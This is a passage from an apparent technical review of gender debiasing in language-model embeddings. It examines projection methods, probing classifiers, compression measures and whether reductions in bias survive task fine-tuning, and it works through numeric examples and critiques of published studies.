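Another approach is to measure changes in the embeddings directly, rather than through task performance. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) did this in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* for the static embeddings GloVe, word2vec and FastText. They ran PCA on the differences between the vectors of paired words such as "he" and "she", then removed the first k components from every word's vector for increasing values of k.

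Two of their measures concern bias. Direct bias is the average of |v·g| over neutral words, where v is a word's vector and g the gender direction. The other is WEAT. Two more concern distortion. Mean vector displacement is the average distance that words move:

MVD = (1/N) × the sum of ‖vᵢ − vᵢ′‖ over all N words

where vᵢ′ is the vector after debiasing. Neighbour stability is the share of a word's nearest neighbours that stay the same:

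NS(w) = (number of words among the m nearest neighbours of w both before and after) / m

If the five nearest neighbours of "nurse" were "doctor", "midwife", "surgeon", "patient" and "hospital", and debiasing replaced only "midwife" with "physician", the stability would be 4/5 = 0.8.

The first component explained about 48% of the variance in the pair differences, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten more than 93%. When Kresin and colleagues removed the first component, direct bias fell close to zero in all three embeddings, and removing more made little difference. WEAT changed more slowly and unevenly, and sometimes rose as they removed more components. Displacement grew steadily and neighbour stability declined overall. When they removed each component on its own, only the first had much effect on direct bias, and none had a strong effect on WEAT.

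Some of this follows from the definitions. If g is the first component, projecting it out makes v·g exactly zero for every word. Displacement can't fall either, because removing the components u₁ to u_k moves a word by

√((v·u₁)² + … + (v·u_k)²)

and each further component adds a term that is zero or positive. The 48% also needs care. It is a share of everything that varies between paired words, not only of gender. Nor do ten components with 93% of the variance prove that gender is simple, since n pairs can produce at most n components.

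The results for WEAT and neighbour stability are more informative because they do not follow automatically from the algebra. They suggest that removing more components is a poor way to deal with the associations that survive the first projection, since each removal changes the neighbourhoods further without reliably lowering WEAT. But debiasing should change some neighbourhoods, for example if "nurse" was close to "midwife" partly because both words lean feminine. Kresin and colleagues plot these effects on normalised scales and run no language tasks, so their curves do not show how much usable meaning is lost.

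### What changes in a contextual model

The four measures would need different definitions in BERT, because BERT gives a word a different vector in each context. Averaging a word's vectors over many sentences would give one vector per layer, but could hide damage that occurs in only some contexts. Comparing individual occurrences would preserve those differences, but an occurrence's nearest neighbours may be other occurrences of the same word, which would make the embedding space look more stable than it is.

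The component that all contextual embeddings share can also make displacement misleading. In the earlier three-dimensional example, "she" is (10, 1, 0), "he" is (10, −1, 0) and "nurse" is (10, 0.5, 2). Changing every word's first coordinate from 10 to 5 moves each word by 5 but leaves the distances between them unchanged. Setting the last coordinate of "nurse" to 0 moves it by only 2 but removes everything except gender that distinguishes it from the pronouns, so displacement is larger for the harmless change. The first change would not affect neighbour stability based on distances, but it might affect stability based on cosines.

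The results for static embeddings also assume a projection, which moves a word only along the removed directions. Fine-tuning can move any word in any direction, so neither the displacement formula above nor the finding that one component accounts for most of the direct bias still applies. Later layers can then amplify a small change in an earlier layer or cancel a large one.

The semantic regulariser in context debiasing is a sum of squared displacements over sentences with gendered words, so a low displacement on such sentences would show only that the training had worked as designed. Displacement would be more useful as a measure on sentences that the regulariser does not cover, such as "The nurse checked the chart".

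## Is the gender information gone or only hidden from the test?

A profession word's embedding can be orthogonal to the gender direction and still encode a stereotype in other dimensions. Association tests such as SEAT compare words with gendered words, so they can miss this information. Researchers look for it by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts gender from the embeddings. Probes usually recover a lot of gender information from debiased models, but some of it is stated openly in the text, and a model should keep that part.

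### A stereotype that survives projection

Suppose that "he" is (1, 0) and "she" is (−1, 0), so the gender direction is (1, 0). Hard projection sets the first coordinate of each profession word to zero:

| Stereotype | Original | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Male | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Male | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Female | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Female | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) |

All four professions now have a cosine of zero with both pronouns, so a test based on those cosines shows no bias. But the second coordinate is still positive for the male-stereotyped professions and negative for the others, so a classifier that checks its sign classifies all four correctly. The two male-stereotyped professions have even become more similar; their cosine rose from 0.95 to 1.

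The stereotype remains because the removed direction comes from pronouns, which differ only in the first coordinate. The means of the two groups of professions differ by (3, 2). Projecting out that direction instead moves both groups to the same two points, (−2/13, 3/13) and (2/13, −3/13), so no classifier can separate them. LEACE's guarantee is limited in the same way, because it covers only the labelled embeddings used to fit the transformation.

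A drawback of using the professions themselves is that the second coordinate might distinguish physical work from caring work, and a model can't represent what a nurse does without that distinction. Whether it counts as gender information is partly a matter of definition.

### What remains in static embeddings

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found the same pattern in real embeddings. They tested Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard-debiased word2vec and GN-GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues trained with one coordinate reserved for gender. They excluded words listed as inherently gendered and labelled the rest male or female by their original projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she".

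| Test | word2vec | Hard-debiased word2vec | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classification, accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbours of professions, correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The first test used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two clusters. The algorithm received no gender labels, so overfitting can't explain why the clusters matched the words' original lean so well. The second test trained a non-linear SVM on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. The third counted the male-leaning words among each profession's nearest neighbours and correlated that count with the profession's original bias.

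Gonen and Goldberg explain that most pairs of words stay about as similar as they were. The algebra of hard projection shows why. For two words e₁ and e₂ and a gender direction g of length one,

e₁′·e₂′ = e₁·e₂ − (e₁·g)(e₂·g)

In Bolukbasi and colleagues' embedding, the average occupation word had a gender component of about 0.08. Removing this component by projection changes the inner product of two such words by only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, so "nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" even though it moves away from "she".

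Associations with first names also remained after debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg repeated the WEAT versions of SEAT-6, SEAT-7 and SEAT-8 with male and female names. All three were still significant at the 5% level in both debiased embeddings, although the largest p-value was 0.047. They don't report effect sizes, so it is unclear how much weaker the associations became.

High classification accuracy shows that a word's original gender lean is still predictable, but not that the embedding stores it separately from the word's ordinary meaning. The most female-leaning words included "breastfeeding", "bra" and "mums", and the most male-leaning ones included "training_camp" and "journeyman". "Mums" is gendered by definition, and a classifier could label many of the others by topic, such as clothing or sport.

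Gonen and Goldberg see predictability as the problem. A program that screens résumés could learn from past decisions to favour men based on words associated with them, even if the résumés contain no gendered words. They argue that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it.

### Probing context debiasing

Context debiasing leaves fewer dimensions that could hold gender information than removing one direction does, but a stereotype could remain in the 322 or more dimensions of BERT-base that are orthogonal to every attribute vector.

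Kaneko and Bollegala relied on cosines and didn't train a probe to check for remaining gender information. Their review of earlier work gives a reason to train one. It describes experiments by Elazar and Goldberg in which a model learned to defeat a classifier during training. That classifier did no better than chance, but a new one trained afterwards recovered the protected attribute with high accuracy.

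Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues probed context debiasing in BERT-large and ALBERT-large in *How Far Can It Go?* (2023). They trained a classifier to separate embeddings of feminine and masculine attribute words, then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". The stereotyped words came only from sentences without attribute words, so the gender could not come from a nearby "she". They also tested the classifier on attribute words it had not seen in training, to check that it had not just memorized the training words.

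Two measures summarize the classifier's predictions. Bias accuracy is the share of stereotyped words for which the classifier predicts the stereotyped gender. Mean bias confidence is the average distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. If the probabilities for two words are 0.9 and 0.6, the distances are 0.4 and 0.1 and the mean is 0.25. A model can have high accuracy and low confidence if the classifier predicts the stereotyped gender for most words but with probabilities close to 0.5.

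Tokpo and colleagues conclude that context debiasing, SentenceDebias and training on gender-swapped text hide gender bias but leave significant gender information in the embeddings. Context debiasing is meant to preserve gender in attribute words, so only its results on stereotyped words count as a failure.

This probe also tests for less than Gonen and Goldberg's classifier does. In the worked example, a probe trained on "he" and "she" would use the first coordinate, which is zero for all four professions after projection, so it would detect no stereotype. A probe trained on some of the professions would detect the stereotype from the second coordinate. Training on pronouns therefore limits the probe to stereotypes stored in the same way as the gender of pronouns, whereas a probe trained on professions can use anything that predicts the stereotype.

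Tokpo and colleagues also found that standard bias tests gave conflicting results for BERT-large. Context debiasing greatly reduced bias on a word-level version of SEAT, but increased it on a test of how much a profession changes the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences such as "___ is a doctor". SentenceDebias increased bias on the SEAT test and reduced it on the profession test.

### How easily can a probe find gender?

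A probe's accuracy doesn't show how hard it was to reach. Probes trained on two models' embeddings may both reach 95% accuracy, one after 100 training examples and the other after 100,000. Minimum description length probing measures this difference by counting the bits needed to send the gender labels to someone who already has the embeddings.

With two genders, sending 1,000 labels without using the embeddings takes 1,000 bits. In online coding, the sender transmits a small first block at one bit per label, and the sender and receiver both train a probe on it. They use the probe's predictions to encode the next block, so a label that the probe predicts confidently and correctly takes only a fraction of a bit. Before each later block, they retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far.

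Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) define compression in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* as the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the online code. If the 1,000 labels take 1,000 bits with the uniform code and 250 with the online code, compression is 4. Higher values mean that gender is easier to extract. A probe's confident mistakes add many bits to the online code, so a poor probe can have a compression below 1.

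Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, used this measure on RoBERTa after fine-tuning it to predict occupations from biographies. They debiased the model by changing the training data. Scrubbing deletes names and gendered words. Subsampling drops some biographies so that each occupation has equal numbers of men and women, and oversampling repeats some to reach the same balance.

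They then froze the fine-tuned RoBERTa and trained a new classification layer on the original, unbalanced data. If debiasing had removed gender from the embeddings, the new layer should have had little gender information to use.

The table gives two measures of bias before and after this retraining. For each occupation, the gap is the share of women whom the model classifies correctly minus the same share for men. The first measure is the correlation between this gap and the percentage of women in the occupation. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the gaps.

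| Training data | Compression | Correlation | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 2.39 → 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 2.15 → 2.59 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 1.60 → 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 2.02 → 1.99 |

The subsampled model's predictions were the least biased, but retraining brought most of the bias back. Before retraining, its compression was almost the same as the original model's, so the probe indicated a risk that the predictions did not. Oversampling slightly reduced both measures of bias but doubled compression, and after retraining the oversampled model was the most biased of the four. Scrubbing made gender much harder to extract, and retraining didn't increase the sum of the gaps.

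Another experiment shows that a model's predictions can reveal little about its embeddings. Orgad and colleagues trained only a classification layer on top of the pre-trained RoBERTa, which left the embeddings unchanged. Training that layer on subsampled data reduced the correlation from 0.84 to 0.16.

The evidence linking compression to bias is moderate. Across the fine-tuned RoBERTa models, compression explained 5% of the variation in the sum of gaps before retraining and 45% afterwards. In DeBERTa, a related model, it explained none before and 20% afterwards. The retraining data were also unbalanced, so using gender helped the new layer fit them. The experiment shows what could happen when someone reuses a debiased model, not how the model behaves without retraining.

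Much of the gender information in this experiment is also factual. A RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61, higher than the fine-tuned model's 4.12. A random network has learned no stereotypes, so its probe was probably detecting the names and pronouns in the biographies.

Orgad and colleagues' second experiment addresses profession words more directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for coreference, then used a probe to predict each profession's stereotyped gender from its embedding in WinoBias sentences with the pronouns hidden. They introduced professions gradually so that the probe couldn't succeed by memorising them.

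Adding gender-swapped examples to the training data reduced compression from 1.98 to 1.50. The F1 gap between sentences that fit a stereotype and those that contradict it fell from 6.6 to 2.3 points. After retraining on the original data, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the model never trained on swapped examples. In this case, debiasing removed some of the stereotype from the embeddings, and much of the benefit remained after retraining.

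The pre-trained RoBERTa had a compression of only 0.96 on this task, so a linear probe could not predict the stereotypes of new professions from its embeddings. Training for coreference apparently made the stereotypes easier to extract. The small number of professions makes this result uncertain, but it suggests that fine-tuning can make a stereotype detectable when a probe of the original model would miss it.

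### When debiasing increases what a probe can find

Debiasing can also make a bias easier to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov studied biases unrelated to gender, such as a model's tendency to predict that one sentence follows from another if they share the same words. With one debiasing method, BERT's accuracy on examples designed to make this shortcut fail rose from 39% to 74%. The compression of a probe for word overlap also rose, from 3.2 to 4.9, possibly because the model has to represent the overlap to discount it.

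Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found a smaller increase for gender. They probed every layer of several models, using 396,347 biographies labelled with each person's gender. The table's last column shows the final layer's compression as the number of bits needed for 1,000 labels.

| Model | Debiasing | Compression | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | none | 23.47 | 43 |
| | dropout, added after pre-training | 24.63 | 41 |
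| BERT-large | none | 23.08 | 43 |
| | gender-swapped text, added after pre-training | 20.34 | 49 |
| | gender-swapped text, used in pre-training | 11.98 | 83 |

With dropout, BERT-base improved on all three tests of its predictions (CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet's combined score and DiFair's gender neutrality score), but gender became slightly easier to extract. This is good evidence that dropout failed to remove gender information. It is only weak evidence that dropout added any, because the difference is two bits per 1,000 labels and Zakizadeh and Pilehvar don't report variation between runs.

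Using gender-swapped text throughout pre-training halved BERT-large's compression, the largest reduction the researchers report. Encoding the gender labels still took only 83 bits with the embeddings, compared with 1,000 without them, so gender remained easy to recover.

Their version of context debiasing was among the methods that failed to reduce encoded gender, although they show its compression only as a curve. On BERT-base, it improved the CrowS-Pairs score from 58.0 to 53.4 and StereoSet's combined score from 62.0 to 66.0, but worsened the DiFair neutrality score from 63.9 to 60.5.

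Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count a method as successful only if, in every layer, gender is no easier to extract than in either the original model or a network with random weights, apart from a small tolerance. But the biographies contain names and pronouns, so a model that correctly represents "she" as feminine could fail this test without encoding any stereotype about nurses. A method's failure therefore shows that the model still represents people's gender, but gives little evidence about how it represents profession words.

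The results also depend on which layer is probed. In all the models, gender was easiest to extract from the final layer. Shortly before the final layer, it was harder to extract than from a random network. Probing a single layer could therefore suggest that gender had disappeared even though it was easier to extract from a later layer.

### Evidence that debiasing changes the embeddings

Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *A Representation-Level Assessment of Bias Mitigation in Foundation Models*. They compared BERT-large with a version trained on gender-swapped text, after fine-tuning both to predict which candidates a company would shortlist. In each application, they measured the cosine between the final-layer embeddings of the candidate's gender ("male" or "female") and the job.

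They compared the two sets of cosines with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between two cumulative distributions and is 0 when the distributions are identical. For example, the distance is 0.26 if 60% of the cosines for "male" and 34% of those for "female" lie below some value, and the difference is no larger at any other value.

| Data | Original BERT | Debiased BERT |
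|---|---|---|
| HR | 0.26 (p < 0.0001) | 0.13 (p = 0.0003) |
| Plumber | 0.52 (p < 0.0001) | 0.16 (p = 0.55) |
| 40 synthetic sentence pairs | 0.25 (p = 0.57) | 0.15 (p = 0.98) |

The distance for HR halved but remained significant, while the distance for plumbers fell by more than two thirds and was no longer significant. But the p-value for plumbers implies only about 50 applications for each gender. With so few, a distance has to reach roughly 0.27 to be significant at the 5% level, and even the original HR distance was smaller than that.

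The plumber result is also an odd example of removing a stereotype. The original BERT placed "plumber" closer to "female" than to "male", the opposite of the usual stereotype, and debiasing narrowed that gap.

The synthetic sentences cover more occupations, in pairs that differ only in the gendered word. They could have shown whether the effect extends beyond two jobs, but the difference was not significant even before debiasing. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues infer that debiasing made no artificial changes where the bias was slight. With 40 pairs, the test may have been too small to detect a change.

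The larger problem is that the study measures only cosines with gendered words. In the worked example, projection makes those cosines equal for every profession, but the second coordinate still separates the professions perfectly. A narrower cosine gap therefore doesn't rule out the kind of remaining gender information that Gonen and Goldberg found in embeddings that had also passed this kind of test. The narrower gap does agree with the fall in compression that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured in BERT-large, which suggests that training on gender-swapped text changes more than a model's predictions. Neither result shows that context debiasing does the same.

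### What a probe reveals about harm

A successful probe shows that the embeddings contain information about gender, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrates this with synthetic data. Probes recovered a property with accuracy well above chance even when it had been random noise during the model's training and could not have helped with the task.

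An unsuccessful probe is also ambiguous, because it may be too simple to detect the property. After INLP, for example, a small neural network could still predict gender when linear classifiers could not. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that researchers often take poor performance to mean that a property is absent or unusable.

A model with low compression is not necessarily fair, either. Of the four versions of Orgad and colleagues' RoBERTa, the one with scrubbing had the lowest compression, but the gaps in its performance still correlated at 0.70 with the share of women in each occupation. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that fine-tuning for occupation prediction greatly reduced the gender information a probe could extract, often to less than in a random network. They suggest that much of the remaining bias may come from the classification layer, which a probe of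 the embeddings does not test.

Researchers have to change the gender information in a model and see whether its predictions change to find out whether the model uses that information. Veloso and Schütze did this by switching off neurons in Llama. The difference between encoded and expressed bias also matters in generative models. An informative test of context debiasing would train a probe on the stereotypes of some professions and test it on others, using sentences that don't state anyone's gender. Removing what the probe found would then show whether the debiased model still relied on it.

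## Does the reduction in bias survive training on a practical task?

Most users of BERT and RoBERTa train the model further on a task, such as sorting biographies by profession. After this training, a debiased model is often no fairer than the original. Much of the bias seems to come from the task's training data, which debiasing the model beforehand does not change.

In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko and colleagues tested four versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa, and ALBERT-base. They debiased each of these seven models separately with context debiasing, gender-swapped text and stronger dropout, which gave 28 models including the originals. They scored all 28 on three intrinsic measures of bias, which examine the model itself, and three extrinsic ones, which examine its behaviour on a task.

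The three intrinsic measures are StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and AULA. AULA gives the model a sentence with no words hidden and averages the log-probabilities of all its tokens, weighted by the attention each receives. Each measure is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, minus 50, so the ideal score is zero.

### Three measures of bias in a task

The first extrinsic measure uses online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The model predicts each person's occupation from the biography without its opening sentence, which names the occupation. If the model correctly classifies 60% of the female surgeons and 75% of the male surgeons, the gap in true positive rate for surgeons is 15 percentage points. The bias score averages this gap over all occupations.

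STS-bias uses a task in which the model rates how similar two sentences are. The test compares the rating for "A woman is walking" and "A nurse is walking" with the rating for "A man is walking" and "A nurse is walking". The difference between the two ratings shows which gender the model associates with nurses. The bias score is the absolute value of the correlation, across professions, between this difference and the share of women in the profession according to US labour statistics. Like the effect size in SEAT, this score would not change if debiasing shrank every difference by the same factor.

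NLI-bias uses the inference test of Dev and colleagues, in which the correct answer is always "neutral". Kaneko and colleagues calculate it as the difference between the share of "neutral" answers for sentences about women and the share for sentences about men, so opposite stereotypes can cancel out. Suppose a model wrongly infers that the nurse is a woman and the accountant is a man, but answers "neutral" for a male nurse and a female accountant. It is right half the time for each gender, so its NLI-bias is zero even though both errors are stereotypes.

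### Lower bias in the model, mixed results in the task

All three debiasing methods generally reduced the intrinsic scores. STS-bias, an extrinsic score, also tended to fall, but bias tended to rise on biographies and inference. For uncased BERT-base, context debiasing improved all three intrinsic scores but worsened all three extrinsic ones.

In the 2021 paper, context debiasing slightly raised BERT's overall share of neutral answers. Despite the apparent conflict, this can be consistent with the result for inference, because the share can rise for both genders while the difference between them grows. Some benefits survive task training. In He and colleagues' coreference test, context debiasing narrowed BERT's gaps on WinoBias.

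Tokpo and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT-large, using 14 professions with strong gender imbalances. Context debiasing cut the effect size on their word-level version of SEAT from 1.68 to 0.26, but the true-positive-rate gap rose from 0.135 to 0.140. Since the gap varied by about 0.03 across ten train-test splits, they found no sign that the large intrinsic improvement affected the task.

The design of the biography task helps to explain this. Context debiasing changes the embeddings of words such as "nurse", but the task removes the sentence that names the person's occupation. Tokpo and colleagues suggest that the method may fail because the words on its list are missing from the task's texts or unimportant in them. The classifier in Kaneko and colleagues' experiments also uses only the embedding of a marker at the start of the text, and token-level debiasing does not penalise that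 embedding.

### Bias in the task's texts and labels

Kaneko and colleagues suggest that a debiased model could relearn bias from biased texts, such as the sentence "All Muslims are terrorists", or from labels. The sentences "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" are harmless as a pair, but labeling the first as entailing the second teaches the model that nurses are women.

As evidence of bias in the training data, they counted its gendered words and took the logarithm of the ratio of feminine to masculine words. A negative result means masculine words are more common.

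| Task data | Training examples | Feminine words | Masculine words | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 5,700 | 1,304 | 2,126 | −0.48 |
| Biographies | 251,000 | 20,720 | 35,412 | −0.53 |
| Inference | 392,700 | 55,588 | 139,575 | −0.91 |

The more a task's dataset favoured masculine words, the greater the number of models that became more biased on that task after debiasing. But the datasets that favoured masculine words more were also larger, so longer training could explain the pattern equally well, and three datasets are too few to separate the two explanations. A surplus of masculine words also isn't a stereotype in itself, because it doesn't show which professions those words occur with.

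The explanation based on texts also doesn't match the task training. Kaneko and colleagues describe a model learning biased associations by predicting hidden words, but their task training has the model predict only labels, so a stereotype in the text can affect it only by helping to predict a label. They did not count biased labels, so that explanation remains untested. In the biographies, a model can learn a stereotype even from accurate labels. If most nurses in the data are women, it can improve its predictions by treating "she" as evidence that someone is a nurse.

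### Does bias return during training?

Kaneko and colleagues saved copies of the uncased BERT-base and RoBERTa-large every 500 training steps, up to 5,500 steps. Extrinsic bias rose during training on all three tasks, in both the original and debiased models. They conclude that the models relearn the bias that debiasing had removed.

The rise in bias during training does not by itself show that debiasing wore off. A gender gap can appear only as the classifier learns to tell occupations apart. Before then, it might label everyone a professor, which produces no gap because it recognises all professors and nobody else, whatever their gender. If debiasing had worked and then worn off, the debiased model would start with less bias than the original and gradually approach the original's level. In several cases, however, the debiased model was more biased even early in training, so debiasing had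 no visible benefit for training to remove.

The run was also unusually long for sentence similarity. It lasted 5,500 steps, which is 15 passes through that dataset even at the smallest batch size they considered, 16 examples. Their search for the best training settings used at most five passes.

Training a model without pre-training is a more direct way to test how much bias comes from pre-training. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) trained a RoBERTa with random initial weights to classify biographies with the pronouns removed. Its accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.3% for the pre-trained model, but its gender gaps across occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the pre-trained model. The task data alone can therefore produce much the same pattern of gaps.

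Steed and colleagues also applied SentenceDebias at up to 50 times its normal strength. This changed the model's preference for "he" or "she" in sentences about occupations, but left the gender gaps in the task almost unchanged. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon when the surgeon was a man. They did not test context debiasing, but their experiment with random weights suggests that any method applied before task training would have the same problem.

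Balancing the task data is not a reliable solution either. In a regression, the share of women in an occupation's biographies explained the gaps much better than bias in the pre-trained model did. But when Steed and colleagues gave each occupation equal numbers of men and women, the gaps hardly changed. Orgad and colleagues had more success with balanced biographies, perhaps because their texts still contained pronouns. Balancing stops a pronoun from being a clue to the occupation, so it may have less to correct when the pronouns are already gone.

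### Do intrinsic scores predict bias in a task?

If intrinsic scores were a good guide, models with low scores would also be less biased on tasks. Kaneko and colleagues tested this with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For 28 models, a τ of 0.53 means that the measures agree on about 77% of the 378 pairs, ignoring ties.

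The table gives τ for the models before and after task training. A dagger marks significance at the 5% level.

| Intrinsic measure | Biographies | STS-bias | NLI-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | −0.02 → 0.24 | 0.53† → 0.38† | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| CrowS-Pairs | −0.17 → −0.17 | −0.08 → 0.12 | 0.16 → 0.05 |
| AULA | −0.20 → 0.11 | 0.24 → 0.13 | 0.30† → 0.17 |

Only two of the nine correlations were significant before task training, and only one was afterwards. Just three became stronger, although Kaneko and colleagues had expected training to strengthen the correlations, since a model trained on the task should have absorbed some of the task's bias. The researchers recommend that developers not rely on intrinsic scores alone when deciding whether to use a model.

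That recommendation is sound, but the table doesn't prove that the two kinds of bias are unrelated. With 28 models, τ has to reach about 0.26 to be significant, so the test could miss a modest relationship. The models also come in seven groups of four closely related models, which provide less information than 28 independent ones. And a correlation across all of them mixes differences between models such as BERT and ALBERT with the effects of debiasing, but a developer who debiases BERT needs to know only about the effects of debiasing.

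Later work has not settled the question. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) again finds no correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic measures of gender bias, while *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, with stronger links in some studies of prompting and text generation. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, a thesis from the University of Edinburgh, argues that minor differences between metrics have produced contradictory results that researchers cannot reconcile. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) uses the same kind of metric for the pre-trained model and the task, and finds that bias does carry over in generative models. Those models were prompted without further training, so the finding doesn't contradict the results for BERT.

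### When debiasing carries over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They debiased RoBERTa-base while training it on one task, discarded the classification layer, and trained the rest of the model on new data without further debiasing. To remove gender, they used adversarial training, in which a second classifier is trained to predict gender from the model's representation while the model is trained to make that prediction fail.

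In one experiment, the model was debiased on half of the biographies and then trained on the other half. In another, it was debiased on biographies and then trained for coreference resolution. The table gives the typical gap in true positive rates on biographies, in points, and the F1 gap on WinoBias.

| Training | Biographies | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 13.8 | 8.0 |
| Earlier task without debiasing, then final task | 12.6 | 10.5 |
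| Earlier task with debiasing, then final task | 12.0 | 9.3 |
| Debiasing during the final task | 9.6 | |

On biographies, debiasing in advance reduced the gap by 1.8 points compared with ordinary training. But the same earlier training without debiasing reduced it by 1.2 points, and the remaining 0.6 points are about one standard deviation over three runs. On WinoBias, the debiased model did better than the model with the same earlier training but no debiasing, though worse than a model trained only for coreference. The earlier task had increased the bias, and debiasing offset only part of the increase.

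The evidence that debiasing survives later training is stronger for biases other than gender. Jin and colleagues also studied classifiers that flag harmless tweets in African American English as toxic. The share of harmless tweets in this dialect that the classifier accepted rose from 78.8% to 81.2% when the model was debiased beforehand, but only to 79.0% when it had the same earlier training without debiasing.

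Jin and colleagues tested one model on six datasets covering three kinds of bias, and claimed only that the effect of debiasing partly survives task training. Kaneko and colleagues correctly object that the study covered a single model, but they wrongly say that it used two datasets, both about gender, and that Jin and colleagues argued task training leaves debiased models unaffected.

The studies also debias different things. Adversarial training removes gender from the representation that a classifier uses, and it requires texts labelled with a person's gender. Context debiasing needs no such labels, but it targets individual profession words, which may have little influence on that representation. An effect may therefore survive in one case but not the other. Even so, the two studies' gender results are more similar than their conclusions suggest, since neither shows a clear and lasting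 benefit from debiasing in advance.

Limiting how much task training can change the debiased parameters does not consistently preserve the reduction in bias. Jin and colleagues tested two ways of doing this for hate speech and dialect, freezing the model below the classification layer and penalising changes to it, and neither worked consistently. In one hate-speech experiment, freezing the model increased the gap in false positives from 18.0 to 25.0 points and lowered the F1 score from 56.4 to 47.3. They suggest that a frozen model is less flexible and so relies more on simple, misleading cues.

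### Before, during or after task training

The biography results favour debiasing during the task, since adversarial training reduced the gap to 9.6 points. Tokpo and colleagues compared debiasing the model in advance with changing the task data, and also combined the two. They changed the data either by deleting gendered words and names from the biographies or by adding copies with the gender swapped. Besides the true-positive-rate gap, they measured how much the predicted probability of an occupation changed when they swapped the gendered words in a biography.

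| BERT-large | Task data | Gap | Change after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Original | gendered words deleted | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| Original | swapped copies added | 0.122 | 0.008 |
| Context debiasing | unchanged | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| Context debiasing | gendered words deleted | 0.117 | 0.026 |
| Context debiasing | swapped copies added | 0.122 | 0.008 |
| Pre-trained on swapped text | swapped copies added | 0.116 | 0.007 |

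When Tokpo and colleagues added swapped copies, the predictions became almost independent of explicit gender, whichever model they started from. Context debiasing alone had no effect on this measure. ALBERT-large gave similar results.

The evidence on the gap is weaker. Tokpo and colleagues conclude that combining gender-swapped pre-training with gender-swapped task data works best, but it beats swapped task data alone by only 0.006, well within the variation between splits. The gap remained large even after the model had nearly stopped responding to gendered words, so most of it must come from other differences between men's and women's biographies, such as the work they describe, which swapping pronouns doesn't change.

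Debiasing a model after task training should keep it from relearning the bias, because no further training follows. Drechsel and Herbold tested GRADIEND on four masked language models and GPT-2, applying it before task training, after it, or at both points. They conclude that applying it afterwards prevents task training from overwriting the effect, while applying it beforehand lets developers reuse one debiased model for many tasks.

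Drechsel and Herbold's experiment is too weak to show which order is better. The task was to work out what a pronoun refers to, with only 104 test examples. Of the 20 trained models, 14 scored exactly 63.46% and two scored 36.54%, as we would expect if each gave every example the same answer. Task training without any debiasing moved RoBERTa's StereoSet score from 66.8 to 50.3. The ideal score is 50, but a model that guesses at random would also score about 50. Bias was measured only with StereoSet and SEAT, so the results don't show whether either order makes decisions on a task fairer.

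Another option is to learn the debiasing once and add it to models that have already had further training. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) does this with the generative models Llama and Mistral. Debiasing weights learned on the base models also reduced bias in the versions trained to follow instructions, with little damage to language modelling. The paper concludes from this that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will be essentially unbiased. But the experiment added the weights after instruction training, so it did not test whether debiasing survives that training.

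## Does the approach work in other languages and in generative models?

Gender projection works to some extent in other languages and in generative models, but researchers have to change how they find the gender direction. In Spanish, a direction built from words for women and men also captures grammatical gender. In a generative model, a word's embedding depends only on the text up to and including that word, so the embedding of "nurse" in "The nurse said she was tired" contains no information from "she".

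### Grammar and stereotype in one direction

Spanish nouns are masculine or feminine even when they name objects. "Mesa" (table), for example, takes feminine articles and adjectives, and a model learns these patterns. In an invented example, let the first coordinate be grammatical gender and the second social gender, with positive numbers for feminine:

mujer (woman) = (1, 1), hombre (man) = (−1, −1), mesa (table) = (1, 0)

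The direction from "hombre" to "mujer" is g = (0.71, 0.71), so "mesa" (table) has a gender score of 0.71, half that of "mujer". Projecting out g turns "mesa" into (0.5, −0.5), so the word keeps half its grammatical gender and gains a masculine social component.

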